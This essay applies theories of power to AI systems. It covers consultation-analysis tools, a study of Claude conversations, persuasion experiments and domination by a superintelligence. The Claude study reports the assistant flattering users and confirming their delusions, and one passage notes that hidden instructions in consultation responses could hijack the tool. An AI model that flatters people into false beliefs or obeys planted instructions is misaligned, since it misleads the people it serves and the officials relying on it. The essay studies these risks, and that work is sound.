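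Such circles may be rare in a small group. Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a circle. In the other 204, one option beats both of the others, and no order of voting can defeat it, but whoever draws up the list can defeat it by leaving it out. Control over which options get onto a list is therefore usually a more dependable form of power than control over their order.

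The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal published the second model in 1978. In it, an official called the setter makes a single proposal that voters can only accept or reject, as in some referendums on school budgets. Suppose spending is now at 0 on some scale, the median voter (the one in the middle) wants 4, and the setter wants 10. Each voter prefers whichever outcome is closer to her own ideal. The median voter would reject 10, because it is 6 away from her ideal and the status quo is only 4 away. A proposal of 8 is as far from her ideal as the status quo is, so she is indifferent and it can pass, while 7.9 would certainly pass. If voters could amend the proposal, it would end up at 4, so the rule against amendments moves the outcome about 4 points toward what the setter wants.

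In general, when the status quo q lies below the median voter's ideal point m, the highest proposal that can pass is 2m − q. The worse the status quo is for the median voter, the more the setter can get. If q is −2, the setter can get the full 10, but if q is 3, the most that can pass is 5. For this to work, the setter has to know roughly what the median voter wants, and voters have to believe that no better offer will follow if they reject this one.

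### What consultation tools leave out

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a unit that builds software for the civil service, developed a tool called Consult to analyze the responses. Consult generates a long list of themes for each question, and the officials running the consultation edit and approve it. A language model then assigns each response to the approved themes. DSIT's *Consult*, an official record from the technology ministry, says this automates the initial phase so that analysts can concentrate on the deeper analysis needed to draft the government's response. The final count leaves out any theme that is not on the approved list, however many people raised it.

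Most of the published results concern the later step, in which the model assigns responses to themes. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to a consultation on reforming disability benefits. A single reviewer left Consult's assignments unchanged for 73 percent of responses, while two reviewers gave identical assignments for only 65 percent. The unit concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process at this step. But the comparison favors Consult, because every reviewer started from its assignments and corrected them. Two reviewers who each make a few corrections will usually end up closer to Consult's assignments than to each other's, even if Consult's are poor.

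A similar problem affects the result from a call for evidence about the water industry, in which Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses. According to MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025), a summary of a government release, the tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. Because the tool could agree with either group, it would have matched at least one about 80 percent of the time even if it had matched each only 55 percent of the time, independently.

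The benefits evaluation included an indirect test of the list. Reviewers could mark a response "None of the above" if it raised a topic that the list did not cover, and they did so for 4.5 percent of the 70,738 responses in the larger phase, or about 3,200. The Incubator for AI reasonably took this as reassurance that the list had not missed any common theme, but it is less reassuring about uncommon ones. When the unit tested whether reviewers' corrections would change the ranking of themes, it excluded any theme that fewer than 5 percent of responses mentioned. On a question with 5,000 responses, a point made by more than 200 people could have been left out of that comparison.

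The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports a more direct test. Researchers and paid online workers had identified 165 themes in about 9,100 responses to 11 questions. The tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, analyzed the same responses without access to those themes. On average over five runs, its lists contained 124 of the 165 themes, or 75 percent. The share ranged from 57 to 85 percent across questions.

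That does not mean that a quarter of the public's concerns disappeared. About half of the tool's own themes matched nothing on the human lists, and the department could not tell whether people had missed them or thought them minor, or whether the model had made them up. A second model judged which themes matched, and it also made errors. Most importantly, there is no human baseline. The department found no published study comparing lists that separate human teams drew up from the same responses, and a second human team might also have missed a quarter of the first team's themes.

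In live use, officials saw the tool's list first, read a random sample of responses, and then changed the list. Across 32 questions, the tool's original list contained 90 percent of the main themes they finally approved. The department warns that seeing the list may have anchored the officials' judgment. The share was 77 percent in a survey of people in Kharkiv, Ukraine, and 100 percent in a call for evidence about ports, which drew few enough responses for the team to read them all.

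Technical choices that ministers never see can change the list considerably. The Department for Transport cites an earlier test of 20 language models, which found between 46 and 80 percent of the themes that people had identified. Models in that study scored poorly when they assigned responses to themes they had generated themselves, because any theme they missed at the start was still missing at the end. Whoever picks the model therefore affects which complaints reach the minister, probably without meaning to, which fits Debnam's description of a bias without an author.

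Neither of two evaluations shows whether the lists of themes leave out some groups' concerns more often than others'. The department found no systematic difference between demographic groups in how accurately its tool assigned responses to themes, but it tested only three questions and did not test for bias in generating the themes. The Incubator for AI likewise found that Consult assigned responses about as accurately for people who reported a disability as for others.

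These tools could also widen the agenda. The transport department's guidance recommends that human analysts draw up their themes from 100 to 200 responses. A point that 1 percent of respondents make has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100. The department's tool processes every response and also lists rare points with high policy relevance, which the department calls "golden insights". The model proposes these points, and officials can drop any theme they consider unimportant, but they can restore an omitted point only if they come across it elsewhere.

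People outside government might also learn to use the tools. The department is testing whether someone could hide instructions to the model in a consultation response. If that worked, one respondent could gain agenda power over all the others.

### Briefings, bills and lists of options

The consultation studies measure omissions from a known set of texts. An AI system that drafts a briefing selects from a much larger set, every option that somebody might reasonably consider, and nobody has a complete list of those options to check the briefing against.

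The setter model shows when this matters. Suppose a minister receives a draft bill from an AI system on the evening before a deadline and can only submit it or do nothing. The draft can be far from what she wants and still be better for her than nothing. If she can get three alternatives in a minute, she can move the bill toward her own preference, as voters could if they were allowed amendments. AI might therefore weaken the agenda power of officials who used to control the only draft. That depends on whether she asks for alternatives and whether they differ, since three drafts from one model may all leave out the same option.

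In the model, the setter wants 10. A drafting system need not want anything, and the person who writes its instructions may be the one who benefits. A system may also favor the kinds of policies that were common in its training data without anyone intending it. The minister would get the same narrow draft in either case.

The same applies to individuals who ask a chatbot for advice. Suppose a tenant asks how to challenge an eviction, and the answer lists a letter to the landlord and a call to a charity but not an appeal to a tribunal. If 30 in 100 such tenants would appeal after seeing the option and 10 in 100 would appeal without seeing it, Dahl's M is 0.2. If they would all have heard of the tribunal from a neighbor, the omission has no effect. Any effect of the answer's wording on what she believes or wants is persuasion, a different kind of power.

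### How to detect an omission

The simplest check is to compare the shortlist with the raw material. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, the Department for Transport calculated that officials who read 120 randomly chosen responses could be about 95 percent confident of seeing every main theme. This assumes that each theme appears in at least 5 percent of responses. The sample has about a 30 percent chance of missing a point made by 50 people (1 percent), and an almost 90 percent chance of missing one made by only five. Yet a rare point may be the most important one, for example if the only five wheelchair users who replied all report the same dangerous ramp.

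Giving the same material to several models, or to separate human teams, can reveal points that one of them missed. The department's tool already combines several passes over the responses, shuffling them each time, which improved its results. But models trained on similar text may miss the same points, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. Human teams are more informative if they draw up their lists before seeing the model's. They also cost far more than models, and when the lists differ, someone still has to judge whether one is wrong or both are reasonable.

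A log of rejected options can show what happened between the first draft and the final list. The transport department's tool lets users trace each final theme back to the earlier themes the model built it from. This is useful because an issue can disappear without anyone deleting it. A complaint about broken lifts at stations might end up inside a general theme called "accessible travel", where a minister would never notice it. Some of the department's officials did struggle to choose between one theme for accessible travel and several for different kinds of transport. But the log cannot contain options the model never generated. The tool also writes a comment explaining each choice, but the comment may be a plausible justification that had little to do with how the model arrived at the theme.

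Testers can also plant an issue in the responses. They could take a copy of an old consultation with 5,000 responses, add 50 complaints about broken lifts, run the tool 20 times, and count how many of the lists mention lifts. Repeating the test with five complaints, or with the same complaints in poor English, would show how common an issue has to be and how well people have to write before the tool picks it up. Running the tool on the original file as well would show whether it lists lifts without the added complaints. This check is closer to a controlled experiment than the others, but it covers only issues that the testers thought of. Invented complaints may also be too easy to find. In the test of 20 models that the Department for Transport cites, the models performed much better on responses that a language model had written. Testers could reduce this problem by using real complaints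 from other consultations.

All of these checks start from something somebody wrote down. Springdale's administrators would not have replied to a consultation, and people who expect software to ignore an unusual point may stop making it. To find concerns that nobody raises, researchers would have to compare similar places, as Crenson did. They could privately ask residents of several dozen towns what troubles them, introduce a summarizing tool in a randomly chosen half of the towns, and check a year or two later which of those troubles had reached the council in each group.

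## Power over beliefs and wants

Preference-shaping power secures compliance by forming what people believe or want. If residents had learned from a chatbot that night buses always lose money and attract crime, few would want them, and nobody would need to keep them off the agenda. Private interviews can bring out a grievance that people keep from their council, but few of these residents would have one to report.

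### Consensus, conflict and mechanism

To show that a case involves Lukes's third dimension of power, a researcher has to establish three things. People must appear to accept an arrangement. The arrangement must conflict with their interests, even if they don't know it. And something that a powerful party did, or failed to do, must have produced their acceptance. The second condition rules out cases like a school teaching children to enjoy reading, which shapes what they want without conflicting with their interests. The third is needed because people may put up with an arrangement for reasons unrelated to anything a powerful party did.

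Lukes thinks people may accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, see it as natural and unchangeable, or believe that God ordained it and that it benefits them. He borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, surveyors in India asked widows and widowers about their health. Among the widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows, although women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition. The gap suggests that people can stop noticing a deprivation, or stop thinking of it as one. But the survey cannot show who or what taught the widows not to complain, or whether they felt ill and thought it improper to tell a stranger.

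The social theorist Jon Elster doubted that anyone has to teach such resignation. In the fable, the fox who cannot reach the grapes decides they are sour, and Elster thought people similarly limit their wants to what they can get. He also thought rulers could hardly bring this about on purpose, because the attempt would defeat itself. Lukes replies that Elster gives no good reason for this claim, and that power can shape wants without anyone intending it. Elster is right that resignation alone is no evidence of power, but if somebody put the grapes out of reach, that person's action helped change what the fox wants.

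The evidence for such a claim has to be indirect. Lukes suggests looking at what people do when the pressure on them eases. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci observed that the Church lost enormous numbers of believers when the French Revolution broke its contact with them, and Lukes adds the reaction of Czechs when the communist authorities relaxed their control in 1968. In calmer times, researchers can look at how people respond to chances to escape a low position. Low castes in India regularly tried to rise by adopting Brahmin customs, though outsiders often took the caste system for a real consensus about values. These attempts could mean that low castes accepted the ranking and wanted a better place in it. The mass conversions of Untouchables to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which promised equality, are stronger evidence that they did not accept it.

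Lukes also argues that someone can exercise this power unknowingly, if they could have found out the effects of what they were doing. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if its scientists never noticed the danger, because they could have tested for it. Cigarette companies did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By this standard, a developer whose model shifts its users' opinions exercises power over them even if it never measured the effect, as long as it could have.

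### Gaventa's valley

The best-known field study of the third dimension is John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980). Gaventa had studied with Lukes at Oxford. He wanted to explain why people in the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area in central Appalachia, had often put up with severe inequality and sometimes rebelled against it.

Gaventa first described how industrial power turned the area into a company valley, then followed the rise and defeat of union protest between 1929 and 1933. He then turned to the valley of his own day, covering its voting, the matters that never became local issues, and a reform movement inside the United Mine Workers. He looked for the third dimension of power in the symbols and ideas that affected what people expected, so that the inequality itself no longer seemed to be an issue.

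This order let Gaventa compare the valley with its own past, whereas Crenson had used a second steel town to suggest what Gary might have done. People in the valley had organized and fought, so a timeless mountain culture of passivity cannot explain their later silence. But the same history allows for a simpler explanation. Families who remember losing a fight may keep quiet because they expect to lose again. That would be agenda power, since they would still have the grievance. To establish the third dimension, a researcher has to show that people had stopped wanting a change or had stopped believing that anyone could change their situation.

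Gaventa has since put more weight on resistance. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (2019), which revisits his earlier study, he argued that commentators who explained the region's support for Donald Trump through stereotypes about its culture had overlooked widespread rural activism, past and present. This suggests that the quiet was never complete, though it does not refute his account of how people came to be quiet.

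### Whether the quiet is a pretense

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott argued that slaves, serfs, peasants and prisoners rarely accept their subordination and mostly pretend to. They perform a "public transcript" in front of the powerful, but among themselves, in places like slave quarters and taverns, they share a "hidden transcript" of jokes, folktales, gossip and hopes of revenge. Historians who rely on official records see only the public transcript.

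Scott distinguished a thick and a thin version of the view he was attacking. In the thick version, subordinate people come to believe in the values that justify their position. In the thin version, they only conclude that nothing can change. He thought the evidence counted against both. Slaves and peasants imagined a world without masters, and they rebelled fairly often even though they nearly always lost, so if anything they overestimated their chances.

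Lukes accepts much of Scott's evidence but not his conclusion. Scott's cases come mainly from societies that used open force and left people some places to talk unobserved. Scott himself thought that people under heavy coercion are less likely to believe in what they have to do, because they already have an obvious reason for doing it. If so, willing acceptance is least likely in the cases he studied, and they provide little evidence about milder forms of power. Lukes also points out that people can pretend and believe at the same time. Someone who spends years acting a part may come to agree with some of it.

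For AI systems, the strength of Scott's objection depends on who can observe the user. A person who chats with an assistant at home risks little by disagreeing with it, so her agreement is probably sincere. An employee whose manager has spent heavily on an AI system may praise it in the staff survey and mock it over lunch. To learn the employee's real opinion, a researcher has to ask her where neither the manager nor the system can record the answer.

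### Who decides what people's interests are

The hardest part of Lukes's theory is the claim that people can be wrong about their own interests. Nelson Polsby, a political scientist in Dahl's camp, had already complained that such claims let an analyst accuse a class of "false class consciousness" whenever its members disagree with him. In 1974, Lukes tried to avoid this by leaving the judgment to the people concerned. On his account, B's real interests are what B would choose with relative autonomy, and in particular independently of A's power, for example by taking part in democratic decisions.

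The sociologist Ted Benton replied that an observer still has to choose the conditions under which B's choice counts. The observer must decide how much of A's power has to be removed and how to tell whether a third party, C, is influencing B instead. And if B would have needed a completely different upbringing to choose freely, it is unclear whether the person choosing would still be B.

According to the blog Social Theory Applied, David West thought Lukes's account still justified paternalism, because somebody else ends up saying what B really wants. West proposed instead that A has power over B when A intrudes on B's own formation of her interests. Researchers would then study how B came to want something rather than what she ought to want, which is easier to investigate because a conversation or an advertising campaign leaves records. But everyone forms their wants under the influence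 of parents, teachers and friends, so West's definition still needs a standard for telling an intrusion from an ordinary upbringing.

By 2005, Lukes had conceded that power over people can serve their interests, and that he had been wrong to treat each person as having a single set of interests, when people have many that conflict. A believer who refuses a life-saving operation because she thinks it would damn her has an interest in survival and an interest in living by her faith, and no fact about her settles which is the real one. Lukes concluded that what counts as a real interest depends on what a researcher is trying to explain, and that the researcher has to justify the choice. In Crenson's study of Gary, for example, one could say that the steelworkers' best interest was to have both clean air and jobs. National pollution controls would have made that possible because no town would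 have lost business to another.

Lukes also reinterpreted "false consciousness" as the result of a power to mislead. This power includes censorship, disinformation and presenting something that people could change as if it were a fact of nature. He says it is never more than partly effective, and that those subject to it may see through much of it.

The revised theory works much better for beliefs than for wants. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that she cannot appeal against her eviction when she can. Anyone can show that the chatbot misled her by looking up the law, without deciding what she should value. If the chatbot instead convinces her that a quiet life matters more than winning, there is no comparable fact to check. Lukes cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's report of women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose members quickly stopped approving of traditions of deference they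 had once thought good. He accepts this as evidence about what the women want only if the groups were not themselves pressuring them.

### Persuasion by reasons

If A gives B a good argument and B changes her mind, has A exercised power over her? Lukes was inclined to answer both yes and no, and he saw no way to resolve the conflict. A caused B to think something she would not otherwise have thought, so Dahl's measure of power, M, would be positive. But B accepted the reasons for herself, so it seems wrong to say that A made her change her mind.

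A similar debate has gone on for years about nudging, which means steering people's choices by arranging how options appear, without removing any. Lukes reviews it in his preface for Circus Bazaar. Defenders say nudges help people avoid mistakes. Critics object that nudges rely on people's biases instead of engaging their judgment, and would rather teach people skills such as understanding risk.

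A practical way to separate reasons from other influence is to test whether the influence depends on the reasons being good. Suppose a chatbot convinces residents of a true claim, that a new bus plan will shorten their journeys. A researcher could have it argue for that claim with half of a group, and with the other half argue falsely that the plan will shorten journeys on a route where it will lengthen them. If it persuades both halves equally, its success does not depend on whether the claim is true. Each resident may still have reasoned sensibly from what she heard, but she had no protection against a system that prioritized agreement over accuracy, or against a company that designed it to do so. M would be the same in both halves, so a measure of persuasion cannot by itself show whether the chatbot informed residents or deceived them.

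### What a study of Claude conversations found

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure something close to the third dimension in real conversations with Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, Claude's developer. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead her to believe that the forest is scrubland, or press her into ranking economic needs above nature against her real priorities. She could also ask it to draft a public comment and then send a draft that misstates her view.

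By this definition, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values, and deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. "Authentic values" play the role that real interests play for Lukes, and they raise the same difficulty, since a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are. The researchers therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, looking for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs or in which someone handed over value judgments or value-laden actions to the assistant.

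The study used 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small Claude model discarded the irrelevant ones, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case of potential reality distortion, the assistant might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. The larger model rated potential reality distortion as severe in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,100. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000.

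The rates varied by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 percent for health and under 1 percent for software development, which made up around 40 percent of use.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent (about 270), but none of distorted value judgments. They regard these figures as a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

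More fundamentally, regret is a poor indicator because someone who regrets what a chatbot led her to do has already seen through its influence. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs went on believing them, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. The more completely a system shapes a person's beliefs, the less likely that person is to report it.

The low rates are also less precise than they look. In a validation test, over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating on a four-level scale. That standard is generous, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Errors matter more when what is being measured is rare. If the process wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the reported 0.076 percent. The process could also miss real cases. The researchers warn against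 treating the rates as highly precise, and they had no access to users' other conversations or to users of other companies' models.

The study has no comparison group either. A man who thinks his neighbors are spying on him might have gotten equally firm support from a friend or an online forum.

Users seem to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. The share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

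This looks like the start of a case for the third dimension. The users are satisfied, but a company that benefits when they return may have interests that conflict with theirs, and training on their approval could be the mechanism. The researchers tested part of that mechanism with a preference model, which developers use in training to score replies by how much people would prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude, and checked whether picking the highest-scoring replies made disempowering ones more common. On these invented prompts, the preference model did little to encourage disempowering replies or to discourage them.

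### Argument, selection, wording and companionship

An AI system could shape what people think by making arguments, selecting what they learn, suggesting words for them to use, or having a relationship with them that lasts for months. These routes need different tests because each can leave different evidence.

A chatbot can influence people's beliefs through flattery as well as argument. Sharma and colleagues found that flattery was the most common mechanism in Claude conversations that might have distorted users' beliefs. Users typically asked the assistant to confirm something they already believed, and when it did, they built further on that belief. Outright fabrication was rare. A survey that records only whether people change sides would miss this effect, so it would also have to measure their confidence. If a woman goes from 60 to 95 percent sure that her colleague is lying, her opinion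 is the same, but the chatbot may have changed what she does next.

Selective information can mislead people without a single false statement. Potential distortion was most often about what other people were thinking, a subject on which the user usually chooses what information to give the chatbot. A chatbot given only one partner's account of a quarrel can reason well from it and still judge the other partner unfairly. On social media, the ranking of posts affects which ones people see. To measure its effect, researchers could show two randomly assigned groups the same posts in different orders for several weeks and then compare their opinions. The result would depend on which order they chose for comparison, since even a feed sorted by date favors some posts, such as those by people who post constantly.

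Suggested wording affects what people say, and possibly what they believe. Sharma and colleagues examined 13,172 conversations in which users had handed over actions to Claude to a moderate or severe degree. The most common pattern was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote a message to a partner or relative and the user apparently sent it unchanged. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent such messages and many regretted it at once, with remarks like "it wasn't me". It is harder to detect when someone instead comes to believe the words they sent. Scott mentions Pascal's advice that an unbeliever who wants faith should kneel and pray until it comes, and a person who repeatedly signs letters in favor of a policy might come to support it in a similar way.

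An experiment on suggested wording has to measure both what people write and what they think. Researchers could ask people to write to their council about a bus plan, giving some of them suggested sentences that favor the plan, others sentences that oppose it, and the rest no suggestions. Independent readers would judge which position each letter supports, and a week later the writers would give their own opinions privately. If the suggestions change only the letters, the council gets a false picture of public opinion, but the writers' wants haven't changed.

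Companionship influences people more slowly. Sharma and colleagues identified 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe signs of attachment, in which people most often used Claude as a substitute for a therapist or as a romantic partner. Among conversations with potential for disempowerment, signs of actual disempowerment were more common when users were strongly attached. That might be because attachment makes people easier to influence, or because lonely people in a crisis are more likely both to become attached and to act rashly. John Stuart Mill, whom Lukes quotes on the position of Victorian wives, thought affection and dependence together could produce willing submission. Someone who fears losing a companion has a motive to agree with it regardless of its arguments.

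A study of single conversations cannot show how a relationship with an AI companion changes a person. That would take a trial lasting several months, in which some companions regularly bring up a subject, such as whether to have children, and others never do. If the two groups of users come to differ in their views on that subject but not on others, the companions probably caused the difference. Such a trial would raise ethical problems, since it would try to change people's views on something important to them.

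### Detecting the influence

Randomly assigning exposure is the most reliable way to test any of these routes. Suppose an experiment randomly assigns 2,000 people to two groups of 1,000, and half of each group supports the bus plan at the start. One group discusses the plan with a chatbot that favors it. The other discusses cooking with the same chatbot, so that both groups have talked to a machine.

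| | Discussed the plan | Discussed cooking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support before | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Support the next day | 62% | 52% | 10 points |
| Support a month later | 57% | 53% | 4 points |

In this invented example, support rises by 12 points among people who have the conversation and by 2 points among people who only discuss cooking, so the conversation's effect is 10 points. A month later, 40 percent of that effect remains. Asking people for their opinion beforehand can make them more reluctant to change it, so the researchers might ask only a random half.

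The figures do not show whether people changed their minds for good reasons. Telling them about the influence afterwards can help. The researchers could reveal to half of the first group that the chatbot had instructions to favor the plan, then ask again. This is close to Lukes's test of what B would choose independently of A's power. But a person may reject a sound argument because she dislikes being steered, and a false belief can survive the discovery of where it came from. The result is therefore only informative together with a check of what the chatbot told people:

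| | Its claims were accurate and balanced | Its claims were false or one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| The new opinion survives disclosure | Probably persuasion by reasons | People remain misled |
| The new opinion disappears | People may distrust the source more than the argument | The influence depended on concealment |

Influence can also show up as convergence. If researchers randomly assign people to different models and those who use the same one grow more alike in their opinions, the model is the likely cause. Agreement alone is not a sign of manipulation, since people who learn the same facts should also converge. Shared mistakes are more revealing, just as a teacher suspects copying when several students give the same odd wrong answer. On questions of value, where there may be no wrong answer, a researcher can check whether people who started far apart end up with the same priorities in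 the same order. (Convergence in how people write and present themselves is a separate matter.)

### When nobody is unexposed

All these tests become much weaker once nearly everyone uses similar systems. Suppose using a chatbot raises support for some policy from 50 to 60 percent. Researchers persuade a random group not to use it, but these people still talk to colleagues who do and read articles it helped to write, so their support rises to 58 percent. The experiment would measure an effect of 2 points when the real effect is 10. If support among non-users also reached 60 percent, the experiment would measure no effect, even though the chatbot had changed the views of the whole population.

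Asking people to stop using the system has a similar weakness. A month without it prevents new influence during that month but doesn't remove the opinions they already hold. Gramsci's example of the Church suggests that some beliefs fade without constant repetition, and a pause could reveal those. Other beliefs would survive the pause, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the system had never affected them.

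Measuring attitudes before and after does not help if people had already been using the system for years before the first measurement. Disclosure also becomes less useful, because people would judge it with beliefs they had partly learned from the same system, and some would ask the chatbot whether the disclosure was true. Comparing users of two models shows only how the models' effects differ, so it would not detect an effect they share equally, such as making people more willing to accept official decisions.

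Researchers could still compare current opinions with old surveys, or with opinions in places where the systems arrived late, although much else would differ as well. They could also measure a model's current influence, though not its past influence, by testing it on a new issue that nobody has formed a view on. Developers are in a better position, because they can survey opinions before they release a new model and keep a random group of users on the old one for several months. That would measure the effect of changing models, though neither group could show what people would think if they had never used either model.

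## Power that is held but not used

A company that runs a popular chatbot could at any time instruct it to discourage tenants from appealing against eviction. Until the company does so, nobody's beliefs change and researchers have no effect to measure. Several theorists would say that the company has this power even if it never uses it, and some of them think its users are already less free.

### Two mistakes about power

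In 1987 the philosopher Peter Morriss identified the exercise fallacy, one of two common mistakes about power, which equates power with its use. On this view, a parliament that could repeal a law but doesn't would have no power over it. In *On the Concept of Power*, Parietti (2015) applies the label to the fault Bachrach and Baratz found in Dahl's approach.

Parietti argues that Dahl's definition is also circular, because it defines power by what A can get B to do, and "can" here means "has the power to". He thinks power is a possibility, and that Dahl and others described the conditions for detecting it rather than what it is. If so, a measured effect is a sign of power, but the absence of an effect does not rule power out.

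The second mistake, the vehicle fallacy, equates power with the resources that give rise to it. Whisky can intoxicate because it contains alcohol, but we can't tell from the alcohol content on the label how drunk a particular person will get. Similarly, a company's chips, models and customers are part of what Dahl called the base of its power, but we can't tell from them how much the company will affect others.

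Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that this is no fallacy if researchers measure resources relative to what other people have. A bidder with a million dollars will win an auction if nobody else has more than half a million, but lose if a determined rival has two million. The rules matter too. Dowding cites studies of US state supreme courts, which found that decisions match the first votes cast more often when judges vote in order of seniority than in reverse or random order. A persuasive chatbot could likewise give one political campaign a large advantage, but perhaps very little advantage if its opponents have an equally good one. With Dowding's correction, a list of resources is informative only to someone who can also work out how everyone else would respond.

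### Ability without access

Morriss distinguished ability from what he called ableness. Ability is what someone can do in suitable conditions, and ableness is what they can do in their actual conditions. A pianist on a train has the ability to play a sonata, but she lacks the ableness until she gets to a piano.

The powers of physical objects also depend on conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes both abilities and dispositions, such as fragility, as powers, and Dowding notes that when we call an object fragile, we mean fragile at the temperatures where we normally handle it. A rubber ball that bounces at room temperature will shatter if it is cooled in liquid nitrogen and then dropped. So we cannot fully answer whether a ball is fragile, or an AI model dangerous, without specifying the conditions.

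Suppose a language model can write letters that persuade 30 of every 100 readers to switch to a different energy supplier. Its developer runs it on a computer with no outside connection and deletes everything it writes. The model has the ability to persuade people but not the ableness. If an engineer then connects it to a mailing list of 100,000 customers, it could get about 30,000 of them to switch without any change to the model itself.

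Access can also come before capability. A hospital's old booking program may have permission to change every appointment but be too simple to do anything unexpected with it. If the hospital replaces the program with a much more capable model and copies the permissions across, the new system can do far more than the old one, although nobody has granted new access or done anything that resembles seizing control.

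### Power and luck

A person can get what they want without having power. The political philosopher Brian Barry asked in the title of an article whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. According to *Power and Luck* (2012), he defined power as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction one desires. A farmer in a wet country who wants rain usually gets it, but she has no power over the weather. The same is true of a resident who wants lower taxes in a town where almost everyone else wants them too.

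Dowding extended this idea to people who are systematically lucky because their position in society means that others keep wanting what suits them. If a government props up house prices to protect the banks, homeowners benefit year after year without making the government do anything. Dowding analyzes this kind of luck in terms of how far people's preferences converge.

*Power and Luck* criticizes how both writers distinguish power from luck. U.S. Steel's position in Gary shows why this is difficult. Air pollution would not have stayed off the agenda if the company had lacked the means to hurt the town, but an observer who noticed only the company's silence might call it lucky. One way to tell power from luck is to ask what would have happened if the company had wanted something else. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* fits this test, because it defines agents' power as the extent to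 which they can voluntarily determine whether an outcome occurs. If U.S. Steel could have gotten an ordinance passed by asking for one, it had the power to bring about regulation as well as to prevent it. The farmer has no such power over the rain, because she can't stop it when she wants a dry week.

An AI system that gives users what they already wanted is in the farmer's position, at least as far as its record shows. Suppose two shopping assistants each recommend the kettle that customers would have chosen anyway, and 95 of every 100 customers buy it. Neither assistant has changed anything. The shop then has both of them recommend a different kettle, which only 5 in 100 customers would have chosen on their own:

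| | Recommends the kettle customers wanted | Recommends the other kettle |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 95 of 100 buy it | 10 of 100 buy it |
| Second assistant | 95 of 100 buy it | 80 of 100 buy it |

Dahl's M for the new recommendation is 0.05 for the first assistant and 0.75 for the second, though their records were identical until the shop changed the recommendation. The second assistant's recommendations could presumably have influenced customers before then. Its past good matches may be the reason, since people come to trust advice that has always suited them. Luck of this kind can turn into power, whether the assistant's or the shop's, without anyone noticing.

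### Domination

Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) hold that unused power can make people unfree. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes how their view developed in response to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who distinguished negative freedom, roughly the absence of interference, from positive freedom, roughly self-mastery. Republican philosophers thought this division missed the condition of someone who lives at another's mercy.

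Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary republican theorist, holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. In his later work, interference is arbitrary when the person subject to it does not control it. He gives the example of a rider who lets a bridled horse go where it likes. The horse meets no interference, but it is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

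People can therefore be dominated without interference, as a slave is by a kind master. Conversely, a tax interferes with people's choices but need not dominate them if they can contest it and vote out the government that imposed it. Pettit once called this reciprocal power over those who govern their lives "antipower".

Domination also comes in degrees. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) takes three measures from the political theorist Frank Lovett: how dependent the weaker party is, how far the stronger party's power reaches, and how arbitrarily the stronger party can use it. For example, a tenant who could rent from ten landlords is less dominated than a tenant who could rent from only one.

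Those who think freedom is the absence of interference can reply that only the probability of interference matters. A master who will almost certainly never give an order leaves the slave with nearly all his options. Republicans answer that the slave may spend his days flattering the master to keep it that way. Flattery of this kind is a real cost, but their opponents can count it as well. What remains is a disagreement about whether freedom depends on how likely interference is or on who gets to decide, and no observation will settle that. (Some mathematical measures of power side with the republicans by counting only what a person can guarantee whatever others do.)

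### Sparrow's kind master

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that superintelligent machines might decide to keep us as pets if we are lucky. Some researchers hope to do better by building a friendly superintelligence, a system far smarter than people and well disposed toward them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument that we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. On this argument, we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us because it would be able to interfere in our choices without our control.

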